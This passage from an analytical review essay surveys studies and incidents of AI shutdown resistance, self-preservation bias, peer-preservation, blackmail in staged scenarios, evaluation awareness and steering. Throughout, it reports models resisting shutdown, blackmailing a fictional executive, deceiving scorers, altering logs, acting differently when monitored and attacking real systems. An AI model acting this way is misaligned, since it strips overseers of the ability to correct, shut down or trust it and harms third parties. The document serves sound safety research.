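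One of the researchers replied by distinguishing between narrow and general *instrumental convergence*. In the narrow case, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from completing its current task, and only for as long as that remains true. In the general case, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across tasks, even if instructions can override it. The researcher thought the narrow kind fully explained Palisade's results, and that the results therefore provided no evidence of the general kind.

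The objector replied that the worry had always been about the narrow kind of self-preservation, in which a system resists shutdown only because it works out that staying on would help it achieve its current goal. A system could receive a new goal in every session and resist shutdown each time for this reason, without any lasting attachment to itself. This is a fair reading of the classic argument. Russell's coffee robot, for example, disables its off switch only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

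They still disagreed about how much this matters for safety. The researcher thought people could avoid the worst long-term goals if they can set a model's goal in each session and add plain-language limits that it obeys. The objector asked whether a general instruction to respect the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. Someone conceded in reply that it wouldn't, because the model was in a very strange situation and didn't know what the user intended.

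People also disagree about how strange the situation was. Another commenter compared the version with the advance instruction to a maths quiz in which the examiner has said that if someone tries to take your pen, you should let them. Few people would hide the pen. A defender of the study compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

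Gemini's reasoning gives some support to the escape-room comparison. Among runs in which it didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of those without the advance instruction and 89 per cent of those with it. (Another copy of Gemini made these judgements, and people checked a sample.)

The two diagnoses are compatible. Thorstad's delivery robot values finishing its round at 10 and obeying its operators at 30. If an unclear order to stop makes it think compliance matters only a little, it might value obeying at 5 and carry on. If the order is clear, it values obeying at 30 and stops. In both cases the robot has a reason to resist because it values finishing the round, and the wording of the order determines whether it acts on that reason.

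One commenter suggested giving a model the competing goal through training instead of its instructions. If the model still resisted shutdown, unclear instructions would be a much less likely explanation. A defender of the study expected stronger resistance in such a test.

Thorstad has four reservations about using the Palisade results to predict that future systems will resist shutdown when the consequences would be catastrophic:

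- The models were solving maths problems, so carrying on would have caused no significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions weaken the results.

The lack of serious harm matters a great deal for Thorstad's question, but much less for whether today's agents will interfere with a routine shutdown. His point about Grok 4 applies to the runs in which the prompt told models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The DeepMind follow-up used clearer wording but didn't include Grok 4, the one model that kept resisting under Palisade's milder instructions, so it doesn't show whether that wording would work on Grok 4.

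### Choosing a replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Each model saw the same test scores twice, once in the role of the system already in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

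If the current system scores 80 and the replacement 82, a model could reasonably recommend the switch or decide that two points don't justify the disruption, but its answer shouldn't depend on its role. Migliarini and colleagues measured how often each model recommended keeping the current system when it was in that role but switching when it was the replacement. They call this the *self-preservation rate*.

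| Model | Self-preservation rate over 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A model answering at random would score 25 per cent, but it would recommend against itself in both roles just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that this reverse pattern was extremely rare, so random answering can't explain most of the bias.

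The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close. Models playing the current system cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned. When the same models played the replacement, they dismissed such costs and called a small improvement a critical advantage.

The researchers also asked each model to judge as an outsider, to find out which role was distorting the answers. Across the study, models usually gave the same verdict as outsiders that they gave as the candidate, while those with the highest rates gave a different one when they were the system facing replacement. But when the gap was small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly gave the same verdict as an outsider that it gave as the system in use. Some of its inconsistency therefore came from overselling itself as the candidate, which has little to do with avoiding shutdown.

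An agent whose only goal was good results for the company would give the same recommendation in either role, so an instrumental reason based on the company's work doesn't explain these findings. A final goal of remaining in service would fit better. So would imitation, since a model given the role of an incumbent may produce the arguments that human incumbents make. The candidate's enthusiasm suggests imitation, because a system that hasn't been installed yet has no place in service to protect.

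Migliarini and colleagues also tried adding sentences to the prompt of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| It should be honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
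| It should put the company's benefit above its own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| It should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The model accepted a successor more readily if the successor was a modified version of itself. We would expect this if, as Bostrom holds, agents care more about their goals continuing than about a particular implementation, because a fine-tuned version is more likely to share those goals. The evidence is firmer for the version without reasoning, because its rate varied by only about 2 points between repeated runs. The reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 points, nearly as much as the drop from 33.2 to 16.7.

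Migliarini and colleagues think the 32.1 per cent rate that remained after an order to accept replacement shows that self-preservation competes with instructions. The data don't require this reading, because a model can also fail to follow an instruction when the rest of its prompt tells it to play a part. Longer reasoning reduced the bias in other models too. In gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot. If the model were carefully pursuing its own survival, we might expect more reasoning to help it find better arguments for staying. However, the researchers note that models that reason for longer may also realise they are in a test.

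The bias persisted when the current system had a known tendency to write malicious or vulnerable code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate stayed at about 78 per cent, while gpt-oss-20b's fell from 55 to 37 per cent.

When the researchers used real product names and published scores, models tended to favour successors from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including models with lower scores, so its very low self-preservation rate may come from excessive deference rather than careful judgement.

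None of these answers affected which system anyone used, and choosing an answer is weak evidence of a motive. Davaripour (2026) makes the same point in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, about a very small model that chose between continuing and stopping in written scenarios. Davaripour tried to shift the model's answers towards stopping by altering its internal activity while it ran. This changed the answer in only 2 of 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in each of those two, the answer changed for only one order of the options.

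Imitation of human text may not be the whole explanation either. Davaripour cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback gave answers that more strongly favored avoiding shutdown. If that result is sound, training after a model has learned to predict text can add to the tendency.

### Protecting other agents

Some models also act to prevent the shutdown of *another* AI, which self-preservation alone can't explain. Yujin Potter and colleagues at Berkeley reported this in 2026 and called it *peer-preservation*. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by a separate team, describes the original design. A model acts as a critic whose work affects whether a second agent stays in service. In one scenario, the critic marks twenty of the agent's answers, and the agent will be retired if its score is below a threshold. The answers are bad enough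 that an honest critic would give a failing score.

In other scenarios, the critic could also edit a file that controlled the shutdown, or move the other agent's stored model to a different server despite instructions to leave it or delete it. One scenario tested whether the critic behaved differently when it thought people were monitoring it. The critic also had a record of past work with the other agent, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

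Potter's team tested eight leading models in six scenarios and found that some protected another AI agent, more so if the two had worked well together. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt didn't mention preserving the other agent. The models read about the relationship in documents they came across during the task.

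The replication covered five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, but the sizes of the effects were less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team repeated its own Gemini test with the same settings, the results had changed too, possibly because Google had updated the model.

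The replicators then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the critic protected the human and the AI, which is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a sequence of three stages: models protecting their own preferences, blackmail under threat of replacement, and peer-preservation. It presents this sequence only as a way to organise the behaviours, and the human comparison is a reason not to assume that these behaviours share a cause.

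The critics may have had an instrumental reason to favour other agents, since a reliable colleague might help with future work. But they also favoured agents they had a bad record with, so usefulness can't explain everything. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) describes two alternatives. The models may have absorbed ideas about loyalty from human writing, or their safety training may have taught them to avoid harm so broadly that they treat deleting a working AI as harmful. The critics protected humans equally, which fits both explanations. Some Claude models openly refused the task as unethical, which fits the second particularly well.

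Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for these results than for Palisade's. When Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke its instructions to save another agent's stored model, its reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict and a justification in 99 per cent of cases. Most transcripts from the newer Kimi K3 showed the same pattern. The exact share is uncertain because a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified these transcripts.

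*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* found that reasoning had no consistent effect on peer-preservation. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, and there was no clear pattern in Kimi K3. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smaller, less capable models generally protected peers more often than the larger ones.

The replicators also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1. But the rate of moving the stored model fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving honestly only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only whether the model moved its stored copy would have thought that training had solved most of the problem.

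### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents could take real actions, and some had chances to give up their own runs to help others, though the evaluation wasn't designed to test self-preservation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit, and a colleague from Redwood Research. According to the report, OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to join the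 attack, apparently more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

Much of what the agents protected was their score. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. On this evidence, they weren't trying to alter the record to avoid being switched off.

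Some agents even tried to reset their own working environments so that the scorer would find no evidence that they had seen answers improperly. A successful reset would also have returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, which an agent that cared most about its own continuity would have had a reason to avoid.

Wijk and colleagues describe other agents running "self-risking experiments", in which they accepted a high chance of failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. Some volunteered to disable the program they needed for their task, with no way to get it back if the experiment failed. In several cases, agents crashed, broke or ended their own runs while supplying useful information. Agents also set up automatic messages to reach the group after they themselves had stopped.

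Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents who volunteered to give up their running process, and its chance of success, described this as "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. The stored model remained, and other copies kept running. Many volunteers also had little to lose, because recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose because it had already seen an answer that would disqualify it.

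So a volunteer needn't have cared much about the others. Suppose it had a 2 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 other agents by 1 percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes of its own and add one expected pass among the others. That is worthwhile if it values another agent's pass at more than a fiftieth of its own. An agent that valued only its own pass would gain nothing by volunteering, so a purely individual goal doesn't explain what these agents did.

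Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack because they thought it would help the shared research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90 per cent quickly took part. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage from the report quoted in a comment on its LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

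Not every agent gave up its run readily. Mother Jones describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay an experiment that would make it fail, and then apparently agreed to it. The agent might have been reluctant to end its run, or might still have hoped to pass its task. It might also have been imitating a reluctant volunteer, since the agents had learned from human writing how members of a group behave under pressure.

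The investigation didn't cover how training produced this behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the agents had learned a goal of helping other agents or were imitating human teamwork. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read by hand in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

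A group of agents can be hard to stop even when its members give up their own runs, because the remaining agents can carry on the work. Much of the organising passed from the agent that started the main message board to a successor with the same task. The attack slowed sharply only after a large share of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. By then, it had also produced little that helped the agents deceive the scorer.

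## Do AI agents behave differently when they believe the consequences are real?

Nearly all shutdown experiments use a staged threat, so their results apply to real shutdowns only if models behave the same way when they think the consequences are real. Researchers have tested this by comparing runs in which a model happened to believe the scenario was real with runs in which it suspected a test, and by trying to change what the model believes. Some models do behave worse when they don't suspect a test, but the evidence that this includes self-preservation is weaker.

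### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues then tested 16 leading models from several developers and published the results in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*.

Each model played Alex, an AI agent that oversees a company's email and can send messages without anyone's approval. Alex learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and replace it with another system, and that Kyle was having an affair. It could accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

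The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only thing that would work. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive was out of reach. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The resulting rates therefore describe models that appeared to have no other effective option. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic described four more kinds of failure in a 2026 follow-up, such as covertly changing code, but these also came from simulations.

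The researchers varied the story to separate a threat to the model from a threat to its goal. In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, the company was moving away from that goal, and the model's replacement would side with the company. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. In a third, the goal conflict remained, but the company guaranteed the model's position. In that version, the model could leak confidential documents to a rival company that seemed to share its goal, though this would not help it survive.

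| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick.

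GPT-4.1 behaved much like an agent that values survival only as a means. It blackmailed Kyle when the new system would abandon its goal, never did so when the new system would share its priorities, and nearly always leaked the documents when its survival wasn't at stake. The comparison is imperfect because the version with shared priorities also removed the model's assigned goal, and with it one reason to act drastically.

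Claude Opus 4 blackmailed almost as often when its successor shared its goals. That looks more like a final goal of surviving, but some models didn't believe the emails describing the successor. One wrote that the successor's priorities "cannot be verified", and an agent that doubts its successor shares its goals has an instrumental reason to resist, as calculated earlier. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes.

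As in Palisade's maths test, the wording of the instructions affected the model's behaviour. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a critic, Wyatt Walls, whose own test suggested that the self-preservation depended on a single line in the instructions, apparently one about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Explicit prohibitions greatly reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent when its instructions prohibited using personal affairs as leverage. Its goal also made a difference. It leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when the goal was individual autonomy, and in 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first.

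### When the model stated that the scenario was real

The researchers then added a notice to Claude Opus 4's instructions, telling the model that it was either in an evaluation or in real deployment and should work out which before going on. They ran this version 500 times.

| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
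| It is a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | Not reported |

Claude blackmailed Kyle in about 59 of the 107 runs where it took the scenario to be real, but in only about 21 of the 324 where it recognised the fiction. This is evidence against the idea that it was playing a part in an obvious fiction, since we would then expect more blackmail when it recognised the fiction. The pattern fits the decision problem in which an agent resists shutdown only when p, the probability it assigns to the shutdown being real, is high enough.

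The belief may not have caused the blackmail. All 500 runs began with the same text, and the model decided for itself whether the situation was real. It made that judgement and chose its action in the same stretch of reasoning, so something else could have produced both. For example, a model that began by remarking on how conveniently the affair had turned up might have come to suspect a test and, for separate reasons, become more cautious about Kyle. Or a model already leaning towards blackmail might have called the situation real to make sense of its plan. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, so we can't be sure what it believed in either group.

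Adding the notice, by contrast, was an intervention. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86 or 96 per cent of runs, depending on the version of the story. With it, the overall rate was between 16 and 30 per cent, depending on what happened in the undecided runs, so raising the question alone cut blackmail by well over half.

Claude's suspicion that it was being tested may explain most of that drop, but probably not all of it, because the rate was well below 86 per cent even in the runs that Claude took for real. Some doubt may have remained in those runs, or a model that stops to consider its situation may behave better whether or not it decides the situation is real.

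### Changing what the model believes

To test whether belief changes behaviour, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the scenario the same. They usually do this by *steering*. They compare a model's internal activity on prompts that sound like tests with its activity on prompts that sound real, find the direction in which the two differ, and add or subtract that direction while the model runs. Tim Hua and colleagues checked the method on a model they already knew behaved differently in tests. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering made the model act in a test more as it does in ordinary use, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was a test.

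Only one steering experiment here includes a figure for self-preservation. Migliarini and colleagues asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Steering Nemotron 49B, an open model, to suppress its awareness of being tested left its self-preservation rate almost unchanged. Steering it to induce that awareness lowered the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent.

The first result may mean only that there was little suspicion to suppress, since just 0.8 per cent of the model's unsteered answers contained words suggesting that it suspected a test. The second fits the blackmail runs, because a model made to suspect a test became more willing to recommend its own replacement. But such words appeared in only 5.2 per cent of the steered answers, and that increase is far too small to explain a drop of nearly 17 points by itself. Either the model often suspected a test without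 saying so, or the steering changed its recommendations in some other way.

Anthropic has used steering on its own models before release since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that this model's awareness of tests grew in the later stages of training. Suppressing this awareness made the model mention tests less and sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses.

thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly helping users with misuse and obeying harmful instructions from an operator. Other tests showed limited effects. The pattern was similar for Claude Mythos Preview, whose tests also measured self-preservation. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the system card (the developer's published report on the model's testing),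 suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

| Model | Change to the model's awareness | Effect on self-preservation | Effect on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 49B | Suppressed | Almost none | Not measured |
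| Nemotron 49B | Induced | Rate fell from 56.7% to 39.9% | Not measured |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressed | Not reported separately | Misaligned responses sometimes rose |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Suppressed | Not reported separately | Modest rise in cooperation with misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Suppressed | Limited | Rise in cooperation with misuse |

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more likely to help with real misuse than its tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same with a real one and refuse it.

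Steering against evaluation awareness could also reduce refusals directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* points out that the direction researchers extract for awareness may overlap with one that controls refusal. Because of this kind of overlap, steering vectors built for unrelated properties can change how easily users get past a model's safeguards. So if awareness and refusals fall together, the drop in awareness may not have caused the drop in refusals. The overlap matters most for misuse, because a refusal direction controls whether the model declines to help. Anthropic also found its clearest effects in misuse.

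Suspecting a test may also make some models behave *worse*. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models misbehave in some tests because researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour. In its experiments, steering OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b towards sycophancy raised awareness of tests about as much as steering it towards scheming did, and models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic appeared better at noticing signs of a test. This explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed least when it stated that it was in a test, but it could apply to other models. It is also a reason not to treat awareness of a test as a sign of a hidden goal.

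### How well can models tell?

How often a model thinks it is being tested depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 judged that it was in a test 99.72 per cent of the time in OpenAI's older evaluations, but only 5.12 per cent of the time in a newer method that imitates ordinary use. In real use, it wrongly judged that it was in a test about 5.38 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 could therefore tell real use from the older evaluations with high accuracy, but not from the newer tests.

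This helps testers measure common faults, but is less useful for studying how models respond to shutdown. A method that imitates everyday conversations will seldom produce a situation where a model is threatened with replacement and has a way to stop it. Testers generally have to invent such situations, and models can more easily recognize invented ones as tests.

Training can also make models more likely to write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that the rate of this *stated* awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. Rates are often higher in the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The rate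 for GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the high setting.

Astra also misbehaved far less than its predecessor in those tests. In one, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, given so much awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

OpenAI has somewhat stronger evidence from replaying more than 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks, with each model taking the final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of these replays and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The difference was still about 57 per cent when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though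 unstated awareness might. The comparison also concerns misbehaviour such as using credentials without permission, which has little to do with avoiding shutdown.

*Unstated* awareness is harder to study. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six open models. They took the term *evaluation awareness* from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. They built a *probe*, a simple formula that scores how test-like a model's internal activity is. Given a test question and a real conversation, the probe at each model's best layer gave the test question the higher score more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

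At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions expressed no awareness of being tested. The probe did not identify the exceptions, because its correlation with stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. A tester who removed every transcript that mentioned a test might therefore keep most of those in which the model was aware of one. However, the probe might be responding only to the difference in style between exam questions and casual chat, which a model can register without concluding anything about who is watching.

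Anthropic now tries to detect when a model's awareness of being tested affects its decisions. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during each audit, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more.

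| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of *how* awareness changed what the model did. A transcript counts in the same way whether the model became more careful because it suspected a test or more reckless, and these have opposite implications for how it will behave in use.

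Even the simpler measures can disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that most evidence showed the model stating awareness more often than earlier models, but one automated audit found the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness, and that monitoring its written reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down.

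Anthropic declined to publish full results for an expanded version of the blackmail experiment because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often wrote that it was in a test, according to a passage from the model's system card that Willison quotes. The suite consisted of many variants of three stories, so Anthropic presumed that the model suspected a test even when it didn't say so. A falling blackmail rate on such stories could mean that developers have trained the behaviour out, or that models have learned to recognise them.

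Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Taking real systems for part of an exercise

A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in all six runs, the model was told in its instructions that its environment was a simulation with no internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic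 and the company that ran the tests.

The task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so the exercise called for attacking what looked like a company's computers. The three models had different beliefs about those computers and acted on those beliefs differently.

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It stopped in none.
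- *Claude Mythos 5* published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, its reasoning noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, and never went back to the question.
- *An internal research model* broke into one company's application while treating everything it found as simulated. Later it worked out that the system had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

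None of this was self-preservation. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own or deliberately trying to escape. It also cautions against comparing the three models, because they faced different situations and nobody controlled the conditions. Only the newest model stopped, which fits with models improving, but one run can't establish that.

The incidents complicate the lesson of the blackmail experiment, because belief in a simulation made harmful actions seem acceptable, whereas Claude Opus 4 behaved better in the experiment when it stated that it was in a test. A model that thinks it is in a test may believe that somebody is judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well. It may also believe that its actions have no real consequences, which removes a reason for care, as with the delivery robot that took a dangerous shortcut because it concluded that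 it was probably in a simulator. A fake company set up by an examiner can suggest both at once, and which belief matters more will depend on what the model thinks the examiner wants to see.

Opus 4.7 fits neither pattern neatly, since it continued the attack even after recognising that the target was real. The instruction to complete the exercise seems to have influenced its behaviour in those runs more than whether the consequences were real.

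The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed the simulation.

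If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI was still investigating whether this was the case when OpenAI published the card, but noted that models in earlier incidents had described real systems as simulated just before attacking them. A model that excuses its behaviour on the grounds that nothing is real can be dangerous if it is sometimes wrong.

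Anthropic's published guidance for Claude would cover both mistakes. Under it, the model may mention that it suspects a test, but it should behave consistently, and it is prudent to act as though the consequences may be real. By that standard, Mythos 5 should have stopped when it noticed that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, even without knowing whether it was there.

The problem has also occurred outside hacking exercises. In October 2026, Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false witness statement about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police during a test. Anthropic took two months to notice, and has since cut internet access for all its internal evaluations. The report doesn't establish whether the model thought the police form was real. Cutting access will prevent more accidents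 of this kind, but it also removes one way a test can resemble ordinary use.

### What a refusal in a suspected test is worth

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe, meaning it never blackmails anyone, or to be like Claude Opus 4, which blackmails 6.5 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 55.1 per cent when it doesn't. The tester threatens to replace the model in ten staged runs, and it refuses to blackmail anyone each time. For simplicity, assume that the runs are independent and the rates are fixed.

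| What the model took the ten scenarios for | Chance that the unsafe model would refuse all ten | Chance that the model is unsafe, given ten refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 51% | 34% |
| Real situations | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If a model suspects it is being tested, ten refusals to blackmail lower the tester's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe only from 50 to 34 per cent. It would take about 120 such refusals to provide as much reassurance as ten by a model that thought the threat was real. If an unsafe model never blackmailed anyone in tests it recognised, refusals in those tests would provide no reassurance, however many there were.

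If a model refuses to blackmail someone when it suspects a test, that shows it can recognise blackmail as something to avoid and can hold back while facing replacement. The refusal is also some evidence of how the model would act in a real situation that it mistook for a test, but it doesn't show why the model held back. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that behaves well in tests because its training happened to fit them from one that behaves well in tests in order to pursue different objectives elsewhere. Test behaviour alone can't tell the two apart. The first might resist a shutdown out of confusion when the circumstances are unfamiliar, while the second might resist as soon as it is confident that nobody is testing it.
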